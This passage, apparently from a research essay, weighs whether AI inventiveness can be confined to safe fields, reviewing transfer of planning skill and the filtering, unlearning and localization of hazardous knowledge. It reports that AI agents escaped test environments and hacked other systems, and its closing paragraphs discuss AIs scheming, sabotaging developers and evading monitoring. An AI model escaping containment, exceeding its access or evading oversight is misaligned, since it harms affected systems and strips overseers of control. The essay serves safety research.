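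On Litt's stricter view, either a model helped to produce the new ideas that Litt thought necessary, or the problem didn't need them. Experts had already wrongly thought that the quasi-Riemann hypothesis needed new ideas. In August, when Claude proved a related result about the zeta function, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that neither people nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself. The proof followed three months later. People are evidently poor at telling in advance which problems can't be solved by recombining known ideas, so a developer can't safely assume that a dangerous task requires a kind of idea that models lack.

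In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates suggests that this may be mathematics' "Move 37". AlphaGo played that move in a 2016 match, and many experts at first thought it was a mistake. The comparison fits the evidence well because AlphaGo surprised many experts without changing the rules of Go.

The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company's Astra model "isn't building new branches of mathematics". Brown has reason to promote the model, which makes his admission more credible.

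### Testing the 2023 prediction

Ruthenis's argument implies that an AI either produces nothing truly novel or is a threat to humanity's existence. No one had produced the 2026 results before, and no catastrophe has followed. Someone who still accepts the argument has to show either that these results aren't truly novel or that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't rule out the threat.

The quasi-Riemann proof fits the description of current models as only combining what people already know, and Brown's remark supports that description too. Someone could conclude that the models have done nothing truly novel, but novelty would then have to mean something like founding a new branch of mathematics, which very few people ever do. A cure that experts called a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas would still be useful to a hospital.

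The other option is to say that current models have the general ability but are still weak. Ruthenis allowed for such a phase in 2023, so this explanation wasn't invented after the fact. On this view, the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence that current models are harmless, since an AI too weak to defeat humanity wouldn't do so whether it was harmless or not. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky making a similar argument about the Riemann proof. Yudkowsky compared it to a company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, when weapons need 90%. The uranium isn't immediately deadly, but the same production line might soon make something that is.

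This reply protects the theory at a price. Suppose someone at the end of 2025 considered Ruthenis's view and a gradual view equally likely. They thought a year of great discoveries without a catastrophe had a 30% chance on the gradual view and only 5% on Ruthenis's. After 2026, their confidence in Ruthenis's view should fall from 50% to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30) ≈ 14%

If they had expected a weak early phase, they might have used 25% instead of 5%, and their confidence would fall only to about 45%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the reply works only for someone who already thought a long, productive weak phase was fairly likely.

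Ruthenis thought instead that the phase might be very brief and hard to use. If the models behind the 2026 results are general, the phase has already lasted at least six months, from the unit-distance result to the Riemann proof. It has also included models from two companies, and people have made very good use of them. Ruthenis was closer to right in thinking that researchers might not recognise the phase, since experts still can't say whether the most famous of these proofs contains a new kind of idea.

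The measurements also look more like differences of degree than the crossing of a threshold. GPT-3.5 solved none of the planning problems, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205, and the scores of the 18 systems in ASI-Bench are spread between 11.50 and 51.60 on the unguided projects. These results don't rule out a sharp threshold, because a test score can rise smoothly while something underlying it changes suddenly. But nobody has found such a threshold, and the theory would need one to explain why a slightly weaker system could not invent anything.

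Ruthenis's side can still make a prediction that doesn't follow from the gradual view. If a single general ability produced the proofs, that ability should also be making models better at other kinds of planning, including kinds nobody trained them for.

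## Does skill at devising plans carry over from one field to another?

If planning is a single skill, confining a system to one field will be difficult, because a hospital that trains its AI to devise better treatments will also make it better at scheming. If models instead learn to devise new plans one field at a time, a developer can train them in useful fields and not in dangerous ones. Researchers have tested this on a small scale by training a model in one field and measuring its performance in others.

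### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. Qwen3-14B-Base is an open model with 14 billion weights, and a base model, meaning it had gone through pre-training but not post-training. They trained one copy by RL, with a reward for correct answers, and fine-tuned another on worked solutions from a larger model.

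The copy of the model trained with RL improved from 60% to 88% on a standard set of mathematics problems. It also improved from 30% to 41% on programming, from 43% to 58% on graduate-level science questions, and from 11% to 65% on ACPBench, which tests reasoning about actions and plans. The fine-tuned copy reached 69% on ACPBench, but fell from 30% to 22% on programming and from 69% to 42% on following instructions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, found a possible reason in the network's features. Fine-tuning quickly adds many highly specialised features, whereas RL largely preserves those of the base model.

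Most of the rise in planning scores probably occurred because the base model had given answers in a form that the scoring program couldn't read, so the rise is weaker evidence for one general skill than it looks. ACPBench consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so a model that guessed would score far more than the base model's 11%. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same base model in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, it scored 54%.

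Huan and colleagues divide the average relative gain on other reasoning tests by the average relative gain in mathematics and get about 80%, which suggests that most of the improvement carried over. With a starting score of 54% for planning, the result falls to about 14%.

Cheng and colleagues also used RL to train a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on mathematics from the same collection. The table shows percentage scores before and after training.

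| Test | Qwen, 14 billion weights | Gemma, 12 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Programming contests (CodeContests) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Refusing when appropriate (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

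Outside mathematics, the two models moved in opposite directions on four of these five tests. One likely reason is that Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while Qwen was a base model. Even after its gain in planning, Qwen scored lower than Gemma had at the start, so training on mathematics may have given it some of the gains that any post-training would. Gemma's results are also weak evidence about carryover, because its MATH500 score rose by only two points and it had little new skill to carry over.

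The last row matters for safety because it shows that training a model in only one harmless field can still change its behavior elsewhere. Both models got worse at deciding when to refuse a request, although their training had nothing to do with requests.

Stronger evidence that planning carries over comes from BoxNet, a puzzle about directing agents to move coloured boxes across a grid. After RL on mathematics, Qwen solved 9.9% of the puzzles on the first try, up from 3.8%. With 1,024 tries per puzzle it solved 51%, up from 34%, and when the training included some programming it solved 67%. Gemma's first-try score fell from 9.1% to 7.3%, but its score with 1,024 tries rose from 16% to 30%. Trouble with the answer format is less likely to explain the gains here, because in 1,024 tries the original model should sometimes have got the format right by accident.

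### Learning a skill or unlocking one

A model can improve in a field it hasn't practised because a new skill carried over, or because training unlocked an ability it already had from pre-training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) has a clear case of unlocking. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model improved by 21% on a mathematics test after RL on eight problems about graphs (networks of points and links), which are too few to teach a model much algebra. Llama models mostly improved only on the kind of problem they had practised.

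In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-weight Qwen base model, each on 5,000 problems from a single field. The logic problems concern an island where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
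| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Practice in any of the fields improved performance in mathematics, but only practice on puzzles improved performance on puzzles by much. If training strengthened a single planning skill, the gains should be more similar across fields. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pre-training and very few puzzles. If so, the gains in mathematics would be another case of training unlocking an ability the model already had.

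The science column may overstate how much skill carried over from mathematics. The test has four options per question, so guessing would score 25%, but every copy started at around 10%. The copy that practised mathematics finished at 20%, still below guessing, and most of its gain may have come from learning to state an answer at all.

Unlocking is a problem for confinement even if no new planning skill carries over, because training a general-purpose model on proofs might make what it has read about war and deception easier for it to use. A system trained from scratch on proofs would have no such knowledge to unlock. The experiments on Qwen and Gemma are therefore better evidence about narrowing a general model than about building a narrow one.

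#### A model of shared strategies

Cheng and colleagues account for both the gains and the losses with a simplified model of how RL works. The AI first picks a strategy from a fixed library and then carries it out. Training makes it pick some strategies more often and others less, and this change spreads to other problems according to how similar they look to the AI. With two strategies and one training problem, their theorem reduces to

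new odds = old odds × mᶜ

Training multiplies an AI's odds of picking the first of two strategies by m on the training problem. On a problem from another field, it multiplies them by m^c, where c is the similarity between the two problems. If m is 16 and c is ½, the odds on the new problem go up fourfold, so an AI that picked the first strategy 20% of the time will now pick it 50% of the time. Suppose the AI always carries out its chosen strategy correctly. If only the first strategy works on the new problem, the AI's success rate rises from 20% to 50%. If only the other strategy works, it falls from 80% to 50%.

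They also compared written solutions to 240 questions, 16 per question from each version of Qwen. After RL on mathematics, the model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7% of its solutions used a strategy that appeared in none of the original model's 16 solutions to the same question. On one programming question, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model usually used a much faster search. Such strategies may have been rare before training rather than absent, since 16 samples could miss a rare one.

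If this picture is right, skill at devising plans consists of many strategies, each useful in some fields. Neither side of the dispute would then be quite right, since the skill is neither a single general ability nor a separate one for each field. Working backwards from a desired result helps with both proofs and fraud, whereas knowing when a polynomial factorises doesn't help with fraud. How much danger a field brings would depend on which strategies work in it.

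### Agents in unfamiliar settings

An agent has to take a series of actions and respond to what happens, whereas a mathematics problem has a single answer. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used RL to train each Qwen agent in one of five simulated settings: an online shop, a search engine, a household, a grid world and a crafting game. They then tested each agent in all five.

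On average, the 7-billion-weight agents gained about 41 points in the setting they had practised and 3.4 points in the others. The 3-billion-weight agents gained 51 and 3.3 points respectively. Skill carried over best where two settings required the same behaviour. After practising with the search engine, the larger agent scored 47% in the shop, up from 29%, because it had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole instruction.

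Training in one setting can also hurt performance in another. An agent trained in the grid world, which lists the permitted actions at every step, came to rely on the list. Its score in the shop, which provides no list, fell from 29% to 10%.

These small averages favour the view that skills are local, but how much skill carries over depends on what the agents practise. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports that agents do better in unfamiliar settings when their training setting presents more information and requires more planning. Adding a little irrelevant detail to what the agents saw also made them more robust in other settings. A developer who wants an agent to stay narrow might therefore train it in plain settings that need little planning, but such an agent would be of little use for curing cancer.

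### When fields interfere with each other

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for specialised AI partly because of negative transfer, in which learning several tasks makes a system worse at some of them. Yang and colleagues found some negative transfer, but the order of training mattered more than the number of fields.

The model scored 38.3% on science after training on science alone. Further training on mathematics reduced this to 25.4%, about the same as guessing. When it trained on mathematics first and science second, it scored 40.8% on science. The drop was larger for logic. After training on science, then mathematics, then logic, the model scored only 64% on logic, even though logic came last, compared with 88% after training on logic alone.

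Mixing the three fields avoided most of the harm. The mixed model scored 80% in mathematics, 40% in science and 95% in logic, while the specialised models scored 83%, 38% and 88% in their own fields. Xi and colleagues found that agents that practised all five settings one after another finished about as well as agents that practised them together.

Fine-tuning seems to do more damage. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on mathematics solutions from a Qwen model, and its scores fell on every test outside mathematics. Some of these drops are suspicious, though. Gemma's score on one science test fell from 37% to exactly zero, more likely because it ran out of space or didn't follow the answer format than because it lost all its scientific knowledge.

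Developers can also reduce interference. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that checks during training which fields produce weight updates that also suit the other fields, and trains the model more on those. Such methods favor skills that carry over, while confinement would require skills to stay within one field.

### Specialists and generalists on the same problems

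The International Mathematical Olympiad allows a larger comparison. Each year, school students try to solve six hard problems, each worth up to seven points.

| Year | System | Type | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry 2 | Specialised in mathematics | 28 |
| 2025 | Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | General-purpose | 35 each |
| 2026 | RedNote's dots-note-3.0 | Language model | 42 |
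| 2026 | Huawei's contest agent | Specialised in contests | 42 |

The 2024 system relied on formal languages (Google DeepMind, 2025) and needed several days of computation, according to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. A year later, OpenAI's model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without tools and within the students' time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* reports that OpenAI said it had not built the model for the Olympiad.

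In 2026 both specialist and generalist systems scored the maximum of 42, so the contest can no longer rank them. Only seven of the 666 students got full marks. Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that the winning model was the lightest of its family. Zhong (2026), writing for the Chinese technology site IT168, describes Huawei's entry as a competition-optimised agent that could call on algebra and geometry programs. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports that an investor also gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and the start-up Axiom Math, and that all four got full marks.

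These results count against the idea that breadth keeps a model from excelling, but they don't show that inventiveness carried over from other fields. General-purpose models are also trained on a great deal of mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, the five easier problems of the 2025 IMO required only abilities that earlier models had already demonstrated.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of protein structure, where specialized systems were still ahead in the last public comparison. The leading entries in the 2024 round of CASP, a blind contest held every two years, built on AlphaFold. That lead may have narrowed since, because AI changes a lot in two years. Goldfeder and colleagues did not test AlphaFold against a general-purpose model, and such a model can also run AlphaFold as a tool.

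Olympiad problems require proofs, which people write down step by step in words and symbols, so a language model can learn from millions of examples and work through a new problem in the same way. People don't work out a protein's shape by writing an argument. AlphaFold uses a network designed for the purpose, and little of what a language model reads would help. Since AlphaFold doesn't plan, its lead is poor evidence that planning skills stay within a field. The Olympiad is closer to the task a hospital would set if it wanted a new line of research.

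### Hacking and biology

Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that the European Commission was asking both companies how they contain and test their models. In December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to investigate them. The agents evidently had some strategic competence, since hacking is part of it. But programming and hacking use many of the same strategies, and the disclosures don't show whether the skill came from unrelated fields.

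In biology, by contrast, Anthropic judged in November 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the company's higher risk threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. Mowshowitz agreed that month in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests for this threshold would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

The standard for biology is much higher than the standard for hacking, so it does not follow that models are good at hacking and bad at biology. Many people can break into a computer, whereas hardly anyone could create a new biological weapon. Anthropic already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached its lower threshold, which concerns known weapons.

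Skill is also easier to test in some fields than in others. Testers can see whether an agent has broken into a computer, but they can't responsibly build a weapon to find out whether a model's design works, so they rely on substitutes such as written questions and expert judgement. These could underestimate a model's ability, or overestimate it if the model answers well on paper but would fail in a laboratory.

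Training probably explains part of the gap. A computer can check a program within seconds, so developers can reward millions of attempts, while one experiment in biology may take weeks. Developers can also deliberately leave out training in some fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes improvements in programming, computer use and scientific reasoning, but Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that the model was weaker at cyberattacks and biological threats, partly because Anthropic had avoided relevant training. If all these abilities came from a single skill, avoiding some of the training should have made little difference.

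But a model that is weak in a neglected field may plan well and lack only a few facts. It could then become dangerous as soon as somebody supplied them, while a model that can't plan in that field would remain harmless. Researchers could tell the two apart by inventing a chemistry with its own substances and rules, giving the model all the facts, and asking it to plan a way to make a particular substance. If it succeeded as often as it does with familiar chemistry, its weakness in the neglected field would probably be a lack of data.

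### Measuring strategy while training on proofs

A more direct experiment would train a model on one isolated field and track its strategic competence as it improves. Formal proofs would suit this well, because they contain nothing about people. At regular intervals, researchers would test the model on harmless strategic tasks, such as negotiating a price, running a simulated company against rivals, or spotting a bluff. They could then calculate

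T = gain in strategic competence / gain in the trained field

Suppose a model's research ability must rise 40 points before it can find a cure, and its strategic competence starts 30 points below the level at which catastrophe becomes possible. The model will reach the cure first if T, the gain in strategic competence for each point gained in research ability, is below 0.75. In Xi and colleagues' larger agents, the gain in other settings was about 0.08 of the gain in the practised one. At that rate, strategic competence would rise only about three points. These scales are invented, and real ones would be hard to construct, but even a rough value of T would be more informative than another proof.

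The experiment would need to distinguish new skill from ability the model already had. Researchers could train a second copy on proofs so easy that they teach it little except how to give an answer, then subtract its gain in strategy from the first copy's. They should also give the proof-trained model and the original the same short course in strategy, since practice in one field can speed up learning in another without improving the first test score. Xi and colleagues found only a slight advantage of this sort in one case, where an agent that had practised shopping before learning the crafting game reached 82.5% in it, compared with 80.9% for one that hadn't.

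Ruthenis's theory predicts something more specific than a high value of T. If general intelligence has a threshold, scores on unrelated strategic tasks should jump together at some point during training, even though the model is practising only proofs. If they rise slowly and at different rates, or hardly rise at all, that would support the gradual view. Researchers would have to repeat the test with larger models, because if T grows with model size, results from small models would be falsely reassuring.

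## Can knowledge of a field be withheld without losing inventiveness?

Even if planning skill carries over from one field to another, a plan still needs facts. A developer could let a general-purpose model become a good planner but withhold the facts needed to cause a particular catastrophe. MIRI's medical AI would be given only medical facts, whereas this model would keep everything outside the withheld field. The hospital would get a far more versatile assistant, as long as the removal didn't also take away something its research needs.

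### Four ways to withhold a field

The most direct method is filtering, which leaves the field out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out texts related to biological threats. A program searched every document for terms such as "pathogen". A small model trained to recognise the subject then checked the documents with at least two of these terms, and the researchers discarded the ones it flagged. A stricter version skipped this check and discarded all documents with at least two of the terms, between 8% and 9% of the total. The researchers then trained models from scratch on what was left.

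Unlearning is meant to erase knowledge from a trained model. One common method, RMU, trains the model further so that text on the unwanted subject produces random activity inside the network, while other text produces much the same activity as before. The model then answers questions on the subject badly, although the knowledge may still be in its weights.

Localization concentrates the knowledge in one part of the network so that developers can delete that part. Normally, each training text can adjust all the weights. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to limit which weights each text adjusts, so that texts on virology, for example, mainly change a part reserved for virology. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) also switched off the reserved part while the model learned from ordinary text, so that the rest of the network learned to work without it.

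*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, GRAM, which adds a small removable module for each sensitive field. Because each module can be kept or removed, one training run with four modules gives 16 versions of a model, where filtering would need 16 runs. A hospital's virologists could use a version that includes virology while everyone else used one without it. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used GRAM in its products and isn't sure it ever will.

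Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline certain requests. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a variant in which the model answers hazardous questions only after a special marker, which the developer's software adds for approved uses. This protects people only while the developer controls that software.

Filtering training texts and deleting a module both remove an ability to the extent that the developer has correctly identified the texts that teach it. Refusal only controls whether the model uses an ability. In practice, unlearning mostly hides the ability it is meant to remove, since the knowledge returns quickly with further training.

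### What happens to the rest of the model

Harmful and harmless material often appear in the same document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from stray phrases in English documents. They therefore removed individual words and phrases about medicine, which stood in for a dangerous field, and kept the rest of each document.

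*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with a kind of unlearning during pre-training. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, one step made the model worse at predicting medical text. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) filtered out documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

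| Study | Largest model | Withheld | Effect on that field | Cost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Texts related to biological threats | Close to guessing on the harder form of the test | None found in unrelated subjects |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Texts on weapons of mass destruction | Correct answers fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25% | No significant drop |
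| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | Close to guessing on two medical exams | Slight loss in biology |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Wikipedia's biology | More knowledge removed than by filtering, for the same general performance | Training about 6% slower |
| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology and other sensitive fields | Nearly the same as filtering | Little or none |
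| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | The most medical fifth of the text | Much worse on medical questions | Some loss in biology, little elsewhere |

Anthropic's results are weaker than they sound. Chen and colleagues report a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge, meaning that the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, so two-thirds of it remained. A different filter, which added a second check by a larger model, even raised the score on harmful knowledge slightly.

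The tests can also mislead. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the standard test of hazardous biology. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a harder version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the alternatives.

Most of the unintended damage falls on neighbouring fields. Glarou and Jaggi measured how much removing medicine lowered the probability a model gave to correct answers on exam questions. In their largest model, the damage to biology was about a seventh of the damage to medicine, and the damage to general subjects was about a twenty-fifth. With filtering alone, the damage to biology was about a third of the damage to medicine. Removing a field more thoroughly therefore doesn't necessarily do proportionally more harm to its neighbours.

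Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The gap was narrower for smaller models. But Roland and colleagues' bigger filtered models were still better at the withheld field than their smaller ones. This matters because the danger depends on how much a model knows, rather than on how far it lags behind a hypothetical unfiltered version. If a developer trains a filtered model with 10,000 times the computing power of an earlier unfiltered model, and filtering still has the effect of dividing computing power by 7,000, the filtered model will know slightly more medicine than the earlier one.

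Filtering training data can make refusal easier to teach. Rathi and Radford trained models to refuse medical questions and answer other questions. The model trained without medical terms refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. But a model trained with whole medical documents filtered out refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

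### How much training brings the knowledge back

To test whether a model has lost its knowledge of a subject, researchers train it further on that subject and count how much text it needs to catch up with an unfiltered model. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, a model that had undergone unlearning caught up after 13 million tokens, while a model trained without biology data needed 85 million. The figure was 92 million both for localization and for stricter filtering that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

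O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted learning the withheld subject through training on about 305 million tokens of text about it. Their comparison models, which had learned the subject and then been put through a form of unlearning, recovered it much sooner. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid the unlearning, so a hospital could accidentally restore dangerous knowledge while adapting a model to its own work.

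Glarou and Jaggi report far smaller numbers. Their largest filtered model caught up after 0.1 million tokens, and the one trained with their own method caught up after 2.09 million, which is 20 times as many but still only about 0.01% of the text used in pre-training.

The way they measured recovery probably explains part of this gap. They counted a model as having caught up when it predicted medical research articles as well as the unfiltered model did. The unfiltered model had learned mostly from educational web pages, so another model could match it partly by picking up the style and vocabulary of research articles, which is easier than relearning medical knowledge. On medical exam questions, the model trained with their method still did worse than the filtered one after considerably more training.

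### Working out what is missing

A model can also recover withheld knowledge from hints in the texts that remain. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) trained language models on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. The models could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, though no single training example revealed its identity. Suppose one document puts the city about 340 kilometres from London, another about 880 from Berlin and a third about 1,050 from Madrid. A filter that checks one document at a time would find nothing to remove, but the three together leave little doubt that the city is Paris.

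The method was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated facts. This is only limited reassurance, because those models date from 2024 and today's are far better at reasoning. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) cites related findings that models which had unlearned one link in a chain of facts still reached the same conclusion by another route.

Working out a missing fact is a form of invention, which is a problem for anyone who wants a middle ground. A model that can find a new cure may also be able to work out a fact that was withheld from it. Withholding facts would then give the least protection in the most useful models.

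Withholding knowledge should work better in experimental sciences than in mathematics, at least until the model can order its own experiments. A mathematician can derive a missing theorem from axioms, given enough time. But biologists learned most of what they know by experiment, and a model can't work out by reasoning alone how an unfamiliar virus behaves in an animal's lungs if nothing it has read bears on the question.

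### Looking it up

Even if a model can't work out a missing fact, somebody can give it a document that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about hazardous biology that a non-expert would find hard but could easily answer after reading the summary of a particular research paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Models that had also undergone a form of unlearning did badly even with the summaries, but no combination of defences they tested withstood both supplied documents and further training.

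The test mostly measured reading comprehension, because each summary contained the answer. To plan a project in an unfamiliar field, a model would have to find the right documents, notice which ones conflict and connect hundreds of facts. A filtered model might be much worse at this than one that had learned the field in training. O'Brien and colleagues also note that people can search for the information themselves, which limits how much the model adds. That argument weakens as models get better at research, because they can read thousands of papers that a person would never get through.

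If a model runs only on the developer's computers, its ability to use supplied documents can be an advantage, because the developer could give approved virologists a virology library and withhold it from everyone else. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues argue in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually* that removing knowledge from a model still helps as models become more capable, because the developer can monitor the documents supplied to it, and because reading millions of words each time takes more computation than already knowing the subject. The extra computation is needed wherever the model runs, but the developer can't monitor the documents if people run the model on their own computers.

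### Do models without the knowledge have worse ideas?

The six studies in the table test whether models can recall facts, predict text or answer ordinary questions. None of them measures inventiveness, and a model could keep its scores on all these tests and still lose some of its ability to invent.

Inventions often connect distant fields. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem by confirming a link between two areas of mathematics that had once seemed unrelated. Suppose a model knows 100 fields, and each invention needs five of them, chosen at random. Removing one field blocks 5% of inventions, and removing ten blocks about 42%. Scores on a benchmark that tests each field separately would fall by only 1% and 10%. Real inventions rely more on neighbouring fields than random choice implies, so losing virology would hurt a hospital more than a mathematician. Doctors use modified viruses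 to carry genes into patients' cells, and the standard test of hazardous biology includes questions about such viruses.

D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Not Knowing*, come closer to measuring inventiveness, and their results suggest the opposite. They trained a 1-billion-weight model from scratch without texts on dental hygiene, then asked it to solve dental problems. An ordinary model mostly suggested additions to existing products, such as a toothbrush with Bluetooth. The model trained without the dental texts proposed a "tongue stone" that people would push around their mouths to clean their teeth.

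Another language model, acting as judge, rated the ideas from the model without dental knowledge as more novel but less feasible than the ordinary model's. A much stronger model with knowledge of dentistry then developed each idea into a proposal. After that, the ideas from the model without dental knowledge were as feasible as the ordinary model's and remained more novel.

D'Ambrosio and colleagues also made 7-billion-weight models forget a topic through extra training that left it out. These models produced more novel ideas about dental hygiene, vaccination and neuroevolution, which designs neural networks by imitating natural selection. They had no advantage on backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. Ignorance of neuroevolution hadn't helped models with 1 billion weights either. The researchers suspect that the models were too weak to produce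 anything interesting about these subjects, with or without knowledge of them.

Telling an ordinary model to pretend it had never heard of the topic didn't work. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports a similar problem with asking modern models to forget recent history. Researchers therefore have to remove the knowledge to test whether a model can do without it.

This is encouraging for a hospital. D'Ambrosio and colleagues ask what a leading model that had never seen the cancer literature might propose about cancer research. But nobody built or tested the dental inventions, and a language model's assessment of an idea is much weaker evidence than a checked proof. The final proposals also depended on a model that had all the withheld knowledge. The experiment measured ideas about the withheld field, while the hospital needs to know how withholding virology affects its model's ideas about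 cancer.

The results also raise a safety concern, because a model can have original ideas about a field even when its developers have withheld knowledge of that field. In the dental experiment, the model lacked the knowledge to make its ideas practical, but an expert could supply that.

### The experiment that is missing

Some of what looks like invention is memory. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes a test in which a 20-billion-weight model had to pick which of two explanations reinterpreted existing ideas. It was right 87% of the time on historical cases under their real names plus two invented cases, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the names were disguised. It still recognised Einstein's relativity, because the factor 1/√(1 − v²) in the equations identifies the theory whatever the symbols are called. The test had only 60 trials in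 each condition, but it shows why a model should be credited with rediscovering something only if it didn't already know it.

One approach is to train only on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes talkie, a 13-billion-weight model trained on English texts published before 1931. Even then, later knowledge can slip in, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* goes further, using reinforcement learning to train a model of pre-1900 texts to explain observations that the physics in those texts couldn't account for, such as radioactive decay. But if the program that scores the answers uses modern physics, the rewards can teach the model the ideas it is supposed to discover.

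These models lack everything that happened after a certain date, so they can't show the effect of removing a single field. Yang proposes a more precise test, in which researchers remove a theorem, every restatement of it and every result that leads to it, then ask the model to prove the theorem again in a language such as Lean. Yang describes the test but reports no results. Deciding what to remove is hard, because the model may remember the answer if researchers remove too little and may lack the means to find it if they remove too much.

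To answer the hospital's question, researchers could train three models from scratch on equal amounts of text. The first model's text would cover every field, the second's would omit the hazardous field, and the third's would omit an equally large field unrelated to the hospital's work. All three would also have to exclude the solutions to a set of difficult research problems in medicine and mathematics. The researchers would count how many of these problems each model solved, using programs or laboratory tests to check the answers. Comparing the third model with the first would show how much of any loss came from less varied training, whatever the subject removed.

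If the complete model solves 30% of the problems, they would need about 1,250 problems per model to detect a fall to 25% with 80% reliability, or somewhat fewer if all the models attempt the same ones. They should also give each model textbooks on the hazardous field and ask it to solve harmless problems there. If the model without virology invents as well as the complete one in medicine but remains poor at virology even with the books, withholding has produced something close to a middle ground. If it catches up after an afternoon of reading, withholding has achieved very little.

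### Facts and skills

Filtering and localization both require a way to identify the texts that teach the unwanted ability. This is fairly easy for virology, which has its own vocabulary and journals. Planning and deception have no such markers, because a model can learn to plan from a recipe, a trial protocol or the history of a war, and can learn how people deceive each other from novels, court reports and poker commentaries.

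O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies. Filtering worked well for hazardous biology, but other researchers found that removing rude or otherwise harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge. Skill at deception differs from both, because a model may be able to deceive without being inclined to, and can get better at deceiving without learning any particular fact.

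More sophisticated filters don't solve this. *Position* (2026) notes that filters based on language models can remove abstract concepts and viewpoints as well as specific facts. A developer could use such a filter to remove every essay about deception. But the training data would still include conversations in which people lie, and the model has to understand what each person believes to predict what they will write next. Turner (2024) similarly observed in *Gradient Routing* that a model trained to help with AI research may learn to model human psychology as part of its general picture of the world.

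Developers can still withhold facts that would make deception more effective. Chen and colleagues suggest removing papers that describe how AIs could scheme or sabotage their developers' work. *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* describes early work on finding discussions of AI safety in training data, in the hope of training models without them. A model that had never read about a particular monitoring system would have more trouble evading it, but it could work out from general knowledge that its developers were probably watching.

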